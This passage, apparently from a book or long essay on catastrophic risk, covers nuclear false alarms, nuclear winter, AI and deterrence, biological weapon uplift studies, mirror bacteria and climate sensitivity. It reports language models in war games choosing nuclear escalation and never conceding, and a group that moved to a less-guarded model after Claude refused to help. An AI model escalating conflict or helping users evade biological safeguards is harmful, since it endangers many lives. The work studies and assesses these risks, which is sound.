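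False alarms continued after relations improved. In January 1995 Russian radar operators picked up a Norwegian research rocket and took it for a possible American missile. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice had not reached the operators. Boris Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase open before the rocket came down, well outside Russia. He had no particular reason to expect an attack that day, which probably made it easier to wait.

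These cases are more alarming if few safeguards remained. If Petrov had passed on the warning, and three further checks each had a 90 per cent chance of catching the mistake, the chance of a launch would have been one in a thousand. If the only remaining check was a frightened leader with a few minutes to decide, it might have been one in ten. The documents do not show which is closer to the truth, so a hazard rate cannot be calculated directly from a list of near misses.

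### Soot, cold and famine

A large nuclear war would kill hundreds of millions of people directly. Whether it would also threaten people in countries that were not bombed depends mostly on the soot from burning cities. If the soot rose into the stratosphere, above the rain that normally washes it out of the air, it could stay there for years and block sunlight. Researchers in the early 1980s called the result nuclear winter.

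In 2022 a team of climate scientists and crop modellers ran six amounts of soot through models of the climate, farming and fisheries. They assumed a war lasting one week, after which countries stopped trading food and gave people half of the grain that now feeds livestock. Using the 2010 world population of 6.7 billion, they estimated how many would starve by the end of the second year:

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons on cities | Killed directly | Starved |
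|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first five cases are wars between India and Pakistan, and the last is a war between the United States, its allies and Russia. Bostrom's threshold for devastation, the death of 15 per cent of humanity, falls between the cases with 16 and 27 million tonnes. On these figures, two countries with a few hundred warheads could devastate civilization without intending to, mainly by starving people in countries outside the war.

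Several of the assumptions are severe. India and Pakistan have about 360 warheads between them, not the 500 assumed. The largest case has 4,400 weapons hitting cities, which is more than the total number of strategic warheads that all states now deploy. The death toll also depends on what survivors do. With 47 million tonnes of soot, the same models leave enough food for everyone if people eat all the crops now fed to livestock, waste nothing and share food equally worldwide. That is very unlikely after a nuclear war, but doing even part of it would prevent many deaths. Ozone loss would add relatively little to the toll. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that 5 million tonnes of soot would cause up to 75,000 extra skin-cancer deaths over a century.

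The deeper dispute is about whether the soot would rise high enough to cause severe, lasting cooling. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues simulated the fires themselves and found that most of the soot from an Indian-Pakistani war would not rise above the weather, so cooling would be limited and short-lived. Earlier modelling had predicted a global nuclear winter from such a war. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) attributes the disagreement to how each group modelled the soot and the kind of fire a bomb would start in a crowded city. Scientists who expect severe cooling object that Reisner's team modelled a suburb with too little to burn, simulated only 40 minutes of fire, and left out the heat released by condensing water vapour, which would carry smoke higher.

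Reisner's team came from Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that university scientists have long tended to find severe cooling, while scientists at weapons laboratories have tended to doubt it. He suspects the laboratories are biased because they would benefit from a strategy that kept a first strike credible. Many of the university scientists want disarmament, so they could be suspected of bias too, and neither suspicion helps determine how high the smoke would rise.

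Congress asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine to review the evidence. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), the resulting report, does not endorse any of the competing views. The committee did no modelling of its own, and fallout was outside its remit. It suggested more realistic wars for others to model, with 2,000, 400, 150 or 1 warheads, and noted that a country would more likely use about half its arsenal than all of it. Every stage adds uncertainty, from the choice of targets to the behaviour of food markets, and the committee found the most uncertainty in how cities burn and how people respond. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

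None of these estimates reaches extinction. Even in the worst case in the table, about a billion people are still alive after two years, some of them in countries such as Australia and New Zealand, where the modelled effects are much milder. Ord did not rate the existential risk from nuclear war higher partly because, with current arsenals, he saw no known scientific pathway from all-out war to human extinction and no solid story of how it could end civilization permanently. The modelling supports him on extinction but provides little evidence about whether survivors could rebuild, because it stops long before that would be clear. Ord's judgement also depended on the size of present arsenals, which he expected to grow.

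### Finding the hidden weapons

AI could weaken deterrence by helping an attacker find the weapons that a state relies on for retaliation. Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks light and most radio waves, and their sounds are faint against the ocean's noise. AI software that combined readings from thousands of underwater sensors, drones and satellites might detect patterns that human analysts miss. AI could also search satellite images for mobile launchers far faster than people can.

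How quickly an attacker can strike a mobile launcher on land matters as much as how well it can find one. Suppose a truck carrying a missile drives at 40 kilometres an hour, and a warhead arrives 30 minutes after the attacker spots the truck. By then the truck could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. If each warhead destroys trucks within 3 kilometres, the attacker needs about 44 warheads to cover that area. If better tracking and closer missiles cut the delay to 10 minutes, about 5 are enough. Cutting the delay to a third reduces the area to a ninth, so modest gains in speed could make a mobile force much easier to destroy.

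Those figures overstate the attacker's chances because they assume the attacker has already found the truck. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft flew well over a thousand missions against Iraq's mobile missiles without one confirmed kill of a launcher. Sensors have improved since then, but a defender can still use tunnels, decoys and bad weather. Finding submarines is harder, because software cannot recover a signal too weak for any sensor to record. A navy would also have to follow every submarine continuously and destroy them all within minutes of each other. Defenders can use AI too, for example to design quieter submarines or identify the patrol routes an enemy watches least.

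A government may react before the technology works. If its leaders believe that their submarines are becoming visible, they might build more warheads, put more of them on alert, or let commanders at sea fire without orders. Each of these steps makes the country harder to disarm in a first strike, but also raises the risk of a war started by mistake. China keeps most of its warheads in storage, so it could put many more on alert.

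### Minutes to decide

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take 10 or 15. AI could analyse warning data faster, which would leave people more of that time to think. James Johnson, whom Kenneth Payne of King's College London cites in a study of AI in nuclear crises, fears that AI will instead leave them less. If one side decides at machine speed, the other may feel it has to do the same, and neither will understand how the other's system reaches its conclusions.

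Making a warning system more accurate might not be enough to make its alarms reliable, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, and a warning system catches 99 per cent of attacks but raises a false alarm one day in 10,000. When an alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is only about 1 per cent. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, that chance rises to only about 9 per cent. A leader who has heard that the new system is ten times better might trust its alarms more than that. Nobody can train or test the system on real nuclear missile attacks either, because there have been none. Petrov had the advantage of judging the warning against what he thought an attack would look like.

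Automation can also encourage caution. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system meant to make retaliation possible even if an attack killed the leadership. Leaders who trust such a system have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. But experiments that Payne cites suggest that a nuclear threat may be more believable when people have less control over carrying it out, which gives governments a motive to automate more of the decision than is safe.

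SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes growing uncertainty about how much AI the nuclear powers are building into their command systems. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before the Shenzhen summit, negotiators were working on a three-way commitment to restrict AI in nuclear command, according to a newspaper report relayed in The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026). The declaration did not include one. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, lists its subjects as fuel, the United Nations, immunity for officials and the old vow about nuclear war. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi thought guardrails for AI were good. Even a firm promise would be difficult to verify, because it is harder for inspectors to check what software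 a general consults than to count missiles.

### Advice from language models

Language models might also affect a crisis if leaders use them for advice. Military staffs are already exploring how models could help with analysis and planning, and a leader with twenty minutes to decide may have little time to question a model's recommendation.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from total surrender to all-out nuclear war and were described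 in words without numbers. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to imitate an accident, and only the side whose action was changed knew it was accidental.

Claude used battlefield nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule escalated a choice that was already extreme. In one of those two cases, GPT-5.2 had described its move as "strictly limited to military targets". Over 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, which ranged from a minimal gesture to complete surrender. The mildest choice any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices.

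GPT-5.2 used battlefield nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint and predicted more of it just before it attacked. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference.

Other experiments have had broadly similar results. By Payne's account, Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated American-Chinese crisis, and found the models considerably more aggressive and very sensitive to the scenario's wording. In 2025 Payne and Alloui-Cros studied nearly 32,000 model decisions in repeated games where each player can cooperate or betray the other. Gemini exploited cooperative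 opponents, while OpenAI's models cooperated even when doing so ruined them. Models evidently differ in how they handle conflict, so a government's choice of model matters.

These results are a poor guide to how a model would affect a real crisis. In Payne's game the models played leaders trying to win, and no real cities were at risk. No people played the same game for comparison, so its high rate of nuclear use might partly reflect the rules. A leader using a model as an adviser could also ask it for alternatives. The lack of concessions is still worrying, because crises often end when someone gives something up. Kennedy helped to end the Cuban crisis by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. If an adviser never suggested such an offer, the leader might have to think of it alone and under time pressure.

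### The case for deterrence

Many strategists think nuclear weapons have saved more lives than they have endangered. Quillette's *Creators and Destroyers of Worlds*, an opinion essay, argues that hydrogen bombs made war between great powers suicidal and that getting rid of them would bring such wars back. Its guess is that a third world war without nuclear weapons could kill more than 90 million people. There has been no direct, full-scale war between great powers since the Korean War. Fear of escalation is very likely part of the reason, although trade, alliances and exhaustion after 1945 may also have contributed. It is hard to say what the world's survival since then shows about the risk of nuclear war.

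If the essay is right about the past, deterrence kept the peace because neither side could disarm the other. AI might weaken that condition, for example by helping states hunt submarines. Someone who credits nuclear weapons with eighty years of peace therefore has more reason to worry about AI-assisted submarine hunting than someone who thinks the weapons made little difference.

Retaliatory forces have several layers, which is more reassuring. To disarm Russia or the United States, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, silos, bombers and, in Russia's case, mobile launchers almost simultaneously, using systems nobody had tested together in war. A single failure could let the victim destroy the attacker's largest cities, so an AI system that was right 95 per cent of the time would not make an attack attractive. If pessimistic estimates of the soot from nuclear fires are right, even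 complete success might starve the attacker's own population, which Ross and others call "self-assured destruction".

Smaller nuclear powers have less of this protection. North Korea has about 60 warheads and no fleet of quiet missile submarines. Its leaders could reasonably fear that better surveillance would expose most of their force, and they could not wait long to find out whether an apparent attack was real.

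## Biotechnology and the danger within reach of small groups

Nuclear weapons need materials that few states can make, but biological weapons do not. Microbes multiply by themselves, and hospitals, universities, breweries and drug companies use much of the equipment that a weapons programme would need. Inspectors who find a hall of uranium centrifuges have a fair idea of its purpose, but a large fermentation tank could be for making vaccines or weapons.

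A contagious disease also keeps spreading after its release. If each infected person infects two others and each round of infection takes five days, one case leads to about a million new cases in the twentieth round, after 100 days, and about a billion in the thirtieth, after 150. Real epidemics slow down well before that because people avoid each other and survivors become immune. But a small release could still do nearly as much damage as a large one, which is not true of bombs.

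Biological techniques are getting cheaper too. Reading a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022. Students now do work that only leading laboratories could do a generation ago, whereas enriching uranium is still a project for governments. Giving up the research behind these techniques would lead to a great many deaths. Rees (2021) notes in *Wagering on catastrophe* that average life expectancy worldwide had risen by seven years in a quarter of a century, and thinks biomedicine could bring larger gains.

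A contagious pathogen is a poor weapon for most attackers because they can't control whom it infects. A government that started a pandemic would probably kill its own citizens. The people most likely to start one on purpose are therefore the apocalyptic residual, the few who would accept that outcome or want it. An attack would also have to be far worse than recent natural pandemics to reach Bostrom's threshold for devastation, which is the death of 15 per cent of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed perhaps 50 million people, under 3 per cent of those alive. The Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's population, so such a disease is possible, but medieval Europe had no vaccines and didn't know what caused plague.

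### State programmes and laboratory escapes

Governments have done most of the work on biological weapons. The American programme ended in 1969, which Joy took as evidence that countries can give up a dangerous technology. The Soviet Union, however, signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then built the largest secret programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. Western governments learned its true size only when senior scientists defected around 1990, and the treaty still has no inspectors.

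In 1979 a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax, which killed at least 66 people downwind. The authorities blamed bad meat until after the Soviet Union collapsed. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so the outbreak ended by itself.

Civilian laboratories have had accidents with diseases that do spread. In 1978, a year after the last natural case of smallpox, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of it after the virus escaped from a laboratory in her building. The virus that causes SARS escaped from laboratories in Asia several times in 2003 and 2004. The influenza of 1977, which killed perhaps 700,000 people, may be a much larger case. The strain had been absent for twenty years and was nearly identical to samples from around 1950, which suggests it had been stored in a freezer. Most explanations involve either a laboratory escape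 or a vaccine trial that went wrong.

Covid, which caused about 15 million excess deaths in its first two years, might be a far worse case. Many of the earliest known patients had links to a market in Wuhan that sold live wild animals, and investigators found genetic traces of susceptible species in the same stalls as the virus. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and Wuhan also has an institute that studied closely related bat viruses. In January 2025 the CIA judged a research-related origin more likely, with low confidence. That June an advisory group to the World Health Organization thought the available evidence favoured a natural origin, but could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not shared the records the group had requested. The answer greatly affects estimates of accident risk, because if Covid came from a laboratory, accidents have already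 killed far more people than biological terrorism has.

### What terrorists have managed

In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon, hoping to keep voters at home during a local election. They made 751 people ill and killed nobody. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, but he died before he could be tried.

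The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had far greater ambitions. According to Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, it ran the most extensive biological weapons programme of any non-state group yet discovered. It had money, a trained biologist and years in which the police left it largely alone. It sprayed what it believed were deadly bacteria and toxins around Tokyo, but nobody is known to have died, and at least one of its strains was harmless. The cult then turned to chemical weapons, and in 1995 its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people.

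Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, drew on interviews with cult members, some on death row, to investigate why the cult had more success with chemical weapons than with biological ones. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, thought the difference came from the kind of skill involved. At the report's launch, he said that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, while growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

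Aum's incompetence is reassuring, but Bleek concludes that repeated failure did not deter the cult, which is worrying. Aum also seems to have had little idea why its attacks were failing, so a knowledgeable adviser might have helped it more than another laboratory.

After Aum and the attacks of September 2001, several prominent Americans predicted a mass-casualty attack with unconventional weapons within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) correctly notes that about a quarter of a century later, no such attack had come. This is evidence against the predictions of an early attack, but weaker evidence against a risk of a few per cent a year or a risk that has since grown.

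### The wager

In 2017 Rees made a public bet with the psychologist Steven Pinker, for $400 according to the British magazine UnHerd. Rees would win if a single biological attack or accident caused a million casualties within a six-month period beginning by the end of 2020. Casualties included people who needed hospital treatment as well as the dead.

Pinker argued that nothing of the kind had ever happened, that plots tend to go wrong, and that few people want senseless destruction. If many did, he reasoned, bombings would happen in every city every day.

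Covid easily passed a million casualties before the deadline. Rees wins his bet with Pinker if the virus came from a laboratory rather than from wild animals, but its origin is still unsettled, so the deadline passed without a winner. The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, expected Rees would probably end up paying and thought that would be the wrong result.

Even a clear win for Pinker would have been weak evidence about the long-run danger. Someone who put the risk at 2 per cent a year would have given him a 92 per cent chance of winning a four-year bet.

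### How many people could do it

Three quantities determine how likely a successful attack is: the number of people able to attempt one (*N*), the share of them who would try (*p*), and the share of attempts that succeed (*s*). If people decide independently, the chance that nobody succeeds is (1 − *ps*)ᴺ, which is almost exactly exp(−*Nps*) when *ps* is small. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

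P = 1 − exp(−*N* · *p* · *s*)

With *p* at one in a million, the formula gives these results:

| People able (*N*) | Share of attempts that succeed (*s*) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 1 | over 99.99% |

As long as the risk is small, doubling any of the three numbers roughly doubles it. AI could raise *N* by explaining specialist knowledge to more people, and raise *s* by helping them find out why an attempt is failing. Its effect on *p* is harder to guess. A plan that looks feasible might tempt someone who would otherwise have given up, but a model might also refuse to help or talk the person out of it.

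The record so far puts an upper limit on the product of the three numbers but does not determine any of them. Suppose no small group has carried out a catastrophic biological attack in fifty years, and the yearly risk was constant. If that risk had been above 6 per cent, the chance of fifty years without such an attack would have been less than 5 per cent. Any lower risk fits the record reasonably well, including risks close to 6 per cent a year, which would be alarming.

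The formula's main weakness is that it assumes ability and intent are independent. If one person in a million would try, that is 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. If ability came only from scientific training, few of them would have it, because training takes years, gives people a career to lose and surrounds them with colleagues who might notice something. But if anybody could gain the ability by asking a machine, those 8,000 would be the ones to ask. The risk would then depend less on how many people in the whole population are able than on how many of the 8,000 could become able.

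The formula also leaves out policing. If the police stop nine plots out of ten, the effect is the same as cutting *s* to a tenth of its value. Large plots are easier to stop because any recruit might give them away. If each recruit has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, a group that needs ten recruits stays secret only 35 per cent of the time. AI might let one person do without some of those recruits, though the company that runs the model could then notice the plot. And the formula counts every successful attack equally, whether it kills five people or five million.

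### What the models know

Language models have a great deal of practical knowledge about virology. The best-known measure of it is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. Its questions cover laboratory problems that experienced researchers solve from memory and judgement, and exclude explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that the test measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

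Each question offers four to ten statements, and a correct answer must identify every true one. Expert virologists who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use the internet but not AI got 22 per cent right. The leading model in 2025 outscored 94 per cent of experts, even on questions chosen to match each expert's specialty, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

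Zhang and colleagues then studied uplift, or how much better people do with AI than without it. They gave eight sets of biology problems to 57 novices, who had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between using AI models and using only the internet. The other 47 could program, and mostly did one task each under one of these conditions. After adjustment, AI raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. On the virology test, novices with AI scored 28 per cent, higher than the experts, while those without it scored 5 per cent.

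The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices sometimes failed to get or use the best answers the models could give. On one long virology task, AI made no significant difference, perhaps because every participant had already received the key paper. That suggests much of the benefit on other tasks came from finding and understanding the right source. Nearly 90 per cent of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

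This is good evidence that AI helps people answer questions, but the study was small, and its participants knew whether they were using AI and did no lab work.

### What novices achieve in the laboratory

The best evidence on practical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study by Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts. In the study, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had eight weeks in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without a teacher on tasks that together imitate producing a virus, using a harmless one. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

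Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance.

AI users did somewhat better on parts of the work. In growing human cells, 69 per cent of them succeeded, against 55 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, where a value below 1 would mean that AI was a hindrance. In the formula above, with a million able people and *s* at 0.1, multiplying *s* by 1.4 raises the chance of a successful attack from about 10 to 13 per cent, and multiplying it by 2.6 raises the chance to 23 per cent.

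The trial was too small to be conclusive. Its designers had expected 19 per cent of people without AI and 40 per cent with it to finish, but far fewer did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

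In November 2026 researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans looked at one task that only 12 of the 77 AI users had completed. Only 29 had followed an approach that could have worked, so as many as 41 per cent of those who had a real chance succeeded. The low completion rate had at first seemed to be a failure of hands-on skill, because 56 people appeared to have chosen the right materials, but many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from a model.

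If all 60 people who requested materials had received good advice and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at everything else. The finding still matters because Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found. Hong's result applies to models from mid-2025, and nobody has yet published a trial of similar size with newer ones.

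### How much does hands-on skill protect people?

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studied the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, argued in a 2014 book that the need for it explains why even well-funded states found biological weapons so difficult to develop. Aum's failures fit that view.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, argues that people rely too much on this barrier. It separates routine skills, which a beginner can learn in days or weeks, from expert judgement, which can take years to develop and includes working out why an experiment has failed in a way nobody has described. It argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only the routine skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year enter an international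 competition to engineer living things.

Active Site's trial partly supports both sides. More than half of complete beginners learned to keep human cells alive without any AI, a task the researchers had expected to be much harder, but hardly anybody finished the whole sequence. If routine skills were enough for a catastrophe, millions of people would already be able to cause one, and with *p* at one in a million it would be a little surprising that nobody has. Either would-be attackers are rarer than that, or the difficult part is the judgement needed to get through many steps in a row. If it is the judgement, AI matters more, because that judgement includes diagnosing failures, which the models do well on the virology test.

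Much of the more worrying evidence comes from one organisation, SecureBio, whose staff worked on the virology test, Zhang's study, the reanalysis and the essay on tacit knowledge. The less worrying evidence includes the Active Site trial. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for that trial but had no authority over its design.

### The developers' own assessments

AI companies have become more worried than the laboratory trial alone would justify. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, uses two thresholds. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but the version for the general public has stricter filters. Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon but, with some uncertainty, that it could not replace the rare experts needed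 to develop a new one.

Known biological weapons are dangerous, but many do not spread between people, and vaccines or drugs exist for several that do. Devastating civilization would more likely require a new one, so the second threshold matters more for existential risk. Models have been getting closer to that threshold. Anthropic wrote that its judgement on this threshold was "much less clear" for the earlier Mythos 5 than for previous models, and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

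MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the September assessment, questioned the evidence and urged Anthropic to run more tests with people and let third parties develop new ones. Few tests anywhere have involved experts. In one that Anthropic ran in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning task with AI and 0.37 without it, though none of the plans looked fully workable. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with experts, the people most likely to get far with a model's help.

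According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed that its biological filters had not covered its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resists attempts to talk it out of its safety training much better than its predecessor did, including on biological requests.

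In September 2026 Anthropic also described five cases, some linked to states, in which scientists had used Claude for biological research that could support weapons. Gounder (2026) notes in *Anthropic report* that one group turned to another company's model with weaker safeguards after Claude refused to help. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who had read the report in advance, described "chilling examples" of state weapons developers using AI, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

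Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar whom Gounder interviewed, was more cautious, and his reading is sounder. He thought it impossible to tell from these cases whether any weapons programme was involved. Public-health researchers study the same diseases, armies have to protect their troops from them, and scientists in blocked countries might hide their location simply to get a better tool. The cases do show that skilled people want AI's help with sensitive biology, which the trials with novices could not have shown, and that they may just go elsewhere if one company refuses.

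### Models that design biology

Chatbots mostly explain what somebody already knows, but another kind of AI learns directly from genetic sequences and proposes new ones. The Arc Institute in California trained one such model, Evo 2, on roughly 9 trillion letters of DNA from across the tree of life, according to *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?* (Igiogbe, 2026). The developers left viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data. Researchers used Evo 2 to design viruses that attack bacteria, called bacteriophages, and some of the designs worked when they built them.

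Bacteriophages cannot infect people, and doctors hope to use them where antibiotics fail. In November 2026, scientists announced that they had used AI-designed viruses to treat a patient with a life-threatening bacterial infection (Words, 2026, *AI medicine breakthrough*).

People disagree about how new the designs were. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, the blogger eukaryote (2026), who has an academic background in bacteriophages, argues that they stayed close to a well-known natural virus. Eukaryote compares the work to training a language model on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of the same poem, giving it that poem's opening lines and then admiring the poem it writes. Igiogbe adds that producing a design that works is different from understanding why it works. A model that can produce variations on one very simple virus may be a long way from designing a disease with chosen effects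 in people, because there is far less data to learn from.

Biological design models would change the access model less than chatbots do. Somebody still has to build and test their designs, so they add few people to *N*. They would mainly affect what a skilled team could make, and therefore how bad the worst attack might be, which the formula leaves out. Pappas's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses* describes research advancing faster than regulation. In September 2026, Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security complained that no American policy required anybody to assess biological models for such dangers.

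### Mirror bacteria

The clearest case of biologists foreseeing a possible catastrophe involves mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and 35 co-authors warned against ever making one.

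Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. The 300-page technical report behind the warning, summarised in McCarty and Moorhouse's *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, raises the possibility of fatal infections in people and the extinction of vulnerable plants and animals. If that is right, a single escape might be impossible to reverse.

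A mirror bacterium might also be weak, because much of the food around it would be made of molecules that are mirror images of the ones it could use. The scientists thought it could find enough food to survive, but nobody can check without making something close to the organism. They concluded that nobody should create one unless strong evidence emerges that it would be safe.

Two of the signatories, writing for Think Global Health, estimated that mirror bacteria were 10 to 30 years away. Kate Adamala, who had been working towards a mirror cell, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that she could list the remaining steps, and that none required a breakthrough that might never come.

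In Bostrom's terms, this would have been a hidden accident if nobody had looked. It is also a good example of what Ćirković hoped for, in that experts identified a dangerous technology and left it alone. Conditions were unusually favourable to restraint. Only a few laboratories were anywhere near building a mirror cell, the most useful mirror molecules can be made without one, and the people best placed to do the work were asking everybody to stop.

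## Slow damage and hidden hazards

A technology can endanger civilization without a war or attack. Billions of people can each do a little harm in the course of ordinary life (Bostrom's Type-2b), or researchers can set off a disaster that none of them foresaw (his Type-0). Climate change is the main real-world example of harm that adds up. Two nuclear tests provide the clearest lesson about hidden hazards.

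### Emissions, sensitivity and damage

The world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to *UNEP* (2026), Carbon Brief's account of the UN Environment Programme's annual report. That is about seven tonnes per person, mostly from heating, transport, food and manufacturing. In his 2024 lecture, Ord divided the danger into three questions: how much people will emit, how much warming that will cause, and how much damage the warming will do. He thought the answers to the first two had improved since he wrote *The Precipice*.

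Many of the worst climate forecasts assumed a scenario called RCP 8.5, the highest of four that scientists commonly used. Ord judged that the world was nowhere near it and was heading somewhere between the lowest two. Emissions grew by 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015, but by only 0.8 per cent a year since 2016. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports that the UN now projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 on current policies, or 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges. Both figures are close to what climate scientists expect from the second-lowest scenario, so Ord's judgement was about right, if slightly optimistic.

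However, the projections have stopped improving. Projected warming under current policies fell from 3.1°C in the 2024 report to 2.8°C in 2025 and has stayed there. Projected warming under pledges has risen since 2025, when IIASA's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* gave a range of 2.3 to 2.5°C.

How much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide causes depends on climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in temperature if its concentration doubles. The doubling alone would add about 1.2°C. Warmer air then holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and clouds change too, so the real figure is higher and much harder to estimate. Each doubling has roughly the same effect, which gives a simple formula for long-run warming from carbon dioxide:

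ΔT = S × log₂(C / 280)

*S* is the sensitivity in degrees and *C* is the concentration in parts per million, which was about 280 before industrialization.

For forty years scientists thought there was about a two-thirds chance that *S* was between 1.5 and 4.5°C. That left about one chance in six that it was higher, and Ord says much of the existential risk came from that possibility. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has since narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C, and puts the chance that *S* is below 5°C at 95 per cent. The lower upper end of the range multiplies the effect of lower emissions. RCP 8.5 reaches about 940 parts per million by 2100, which would eventually mean 7.9°C of warming if *S* were 4.5°C. At 540 parts per million, about the level in the second-lowest scenario, the eventual warming would be 3.8°C if *S* were 4°C.

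Ord points out that the improvements differ in kind. People reduced the danger itself by lowering their emissions below what they would otherwise have been. The estimate of the climate's sensitivity fell because scientists found that the sensitivity had probably never been as high as they feared, and new evidence could push the estimate back up.

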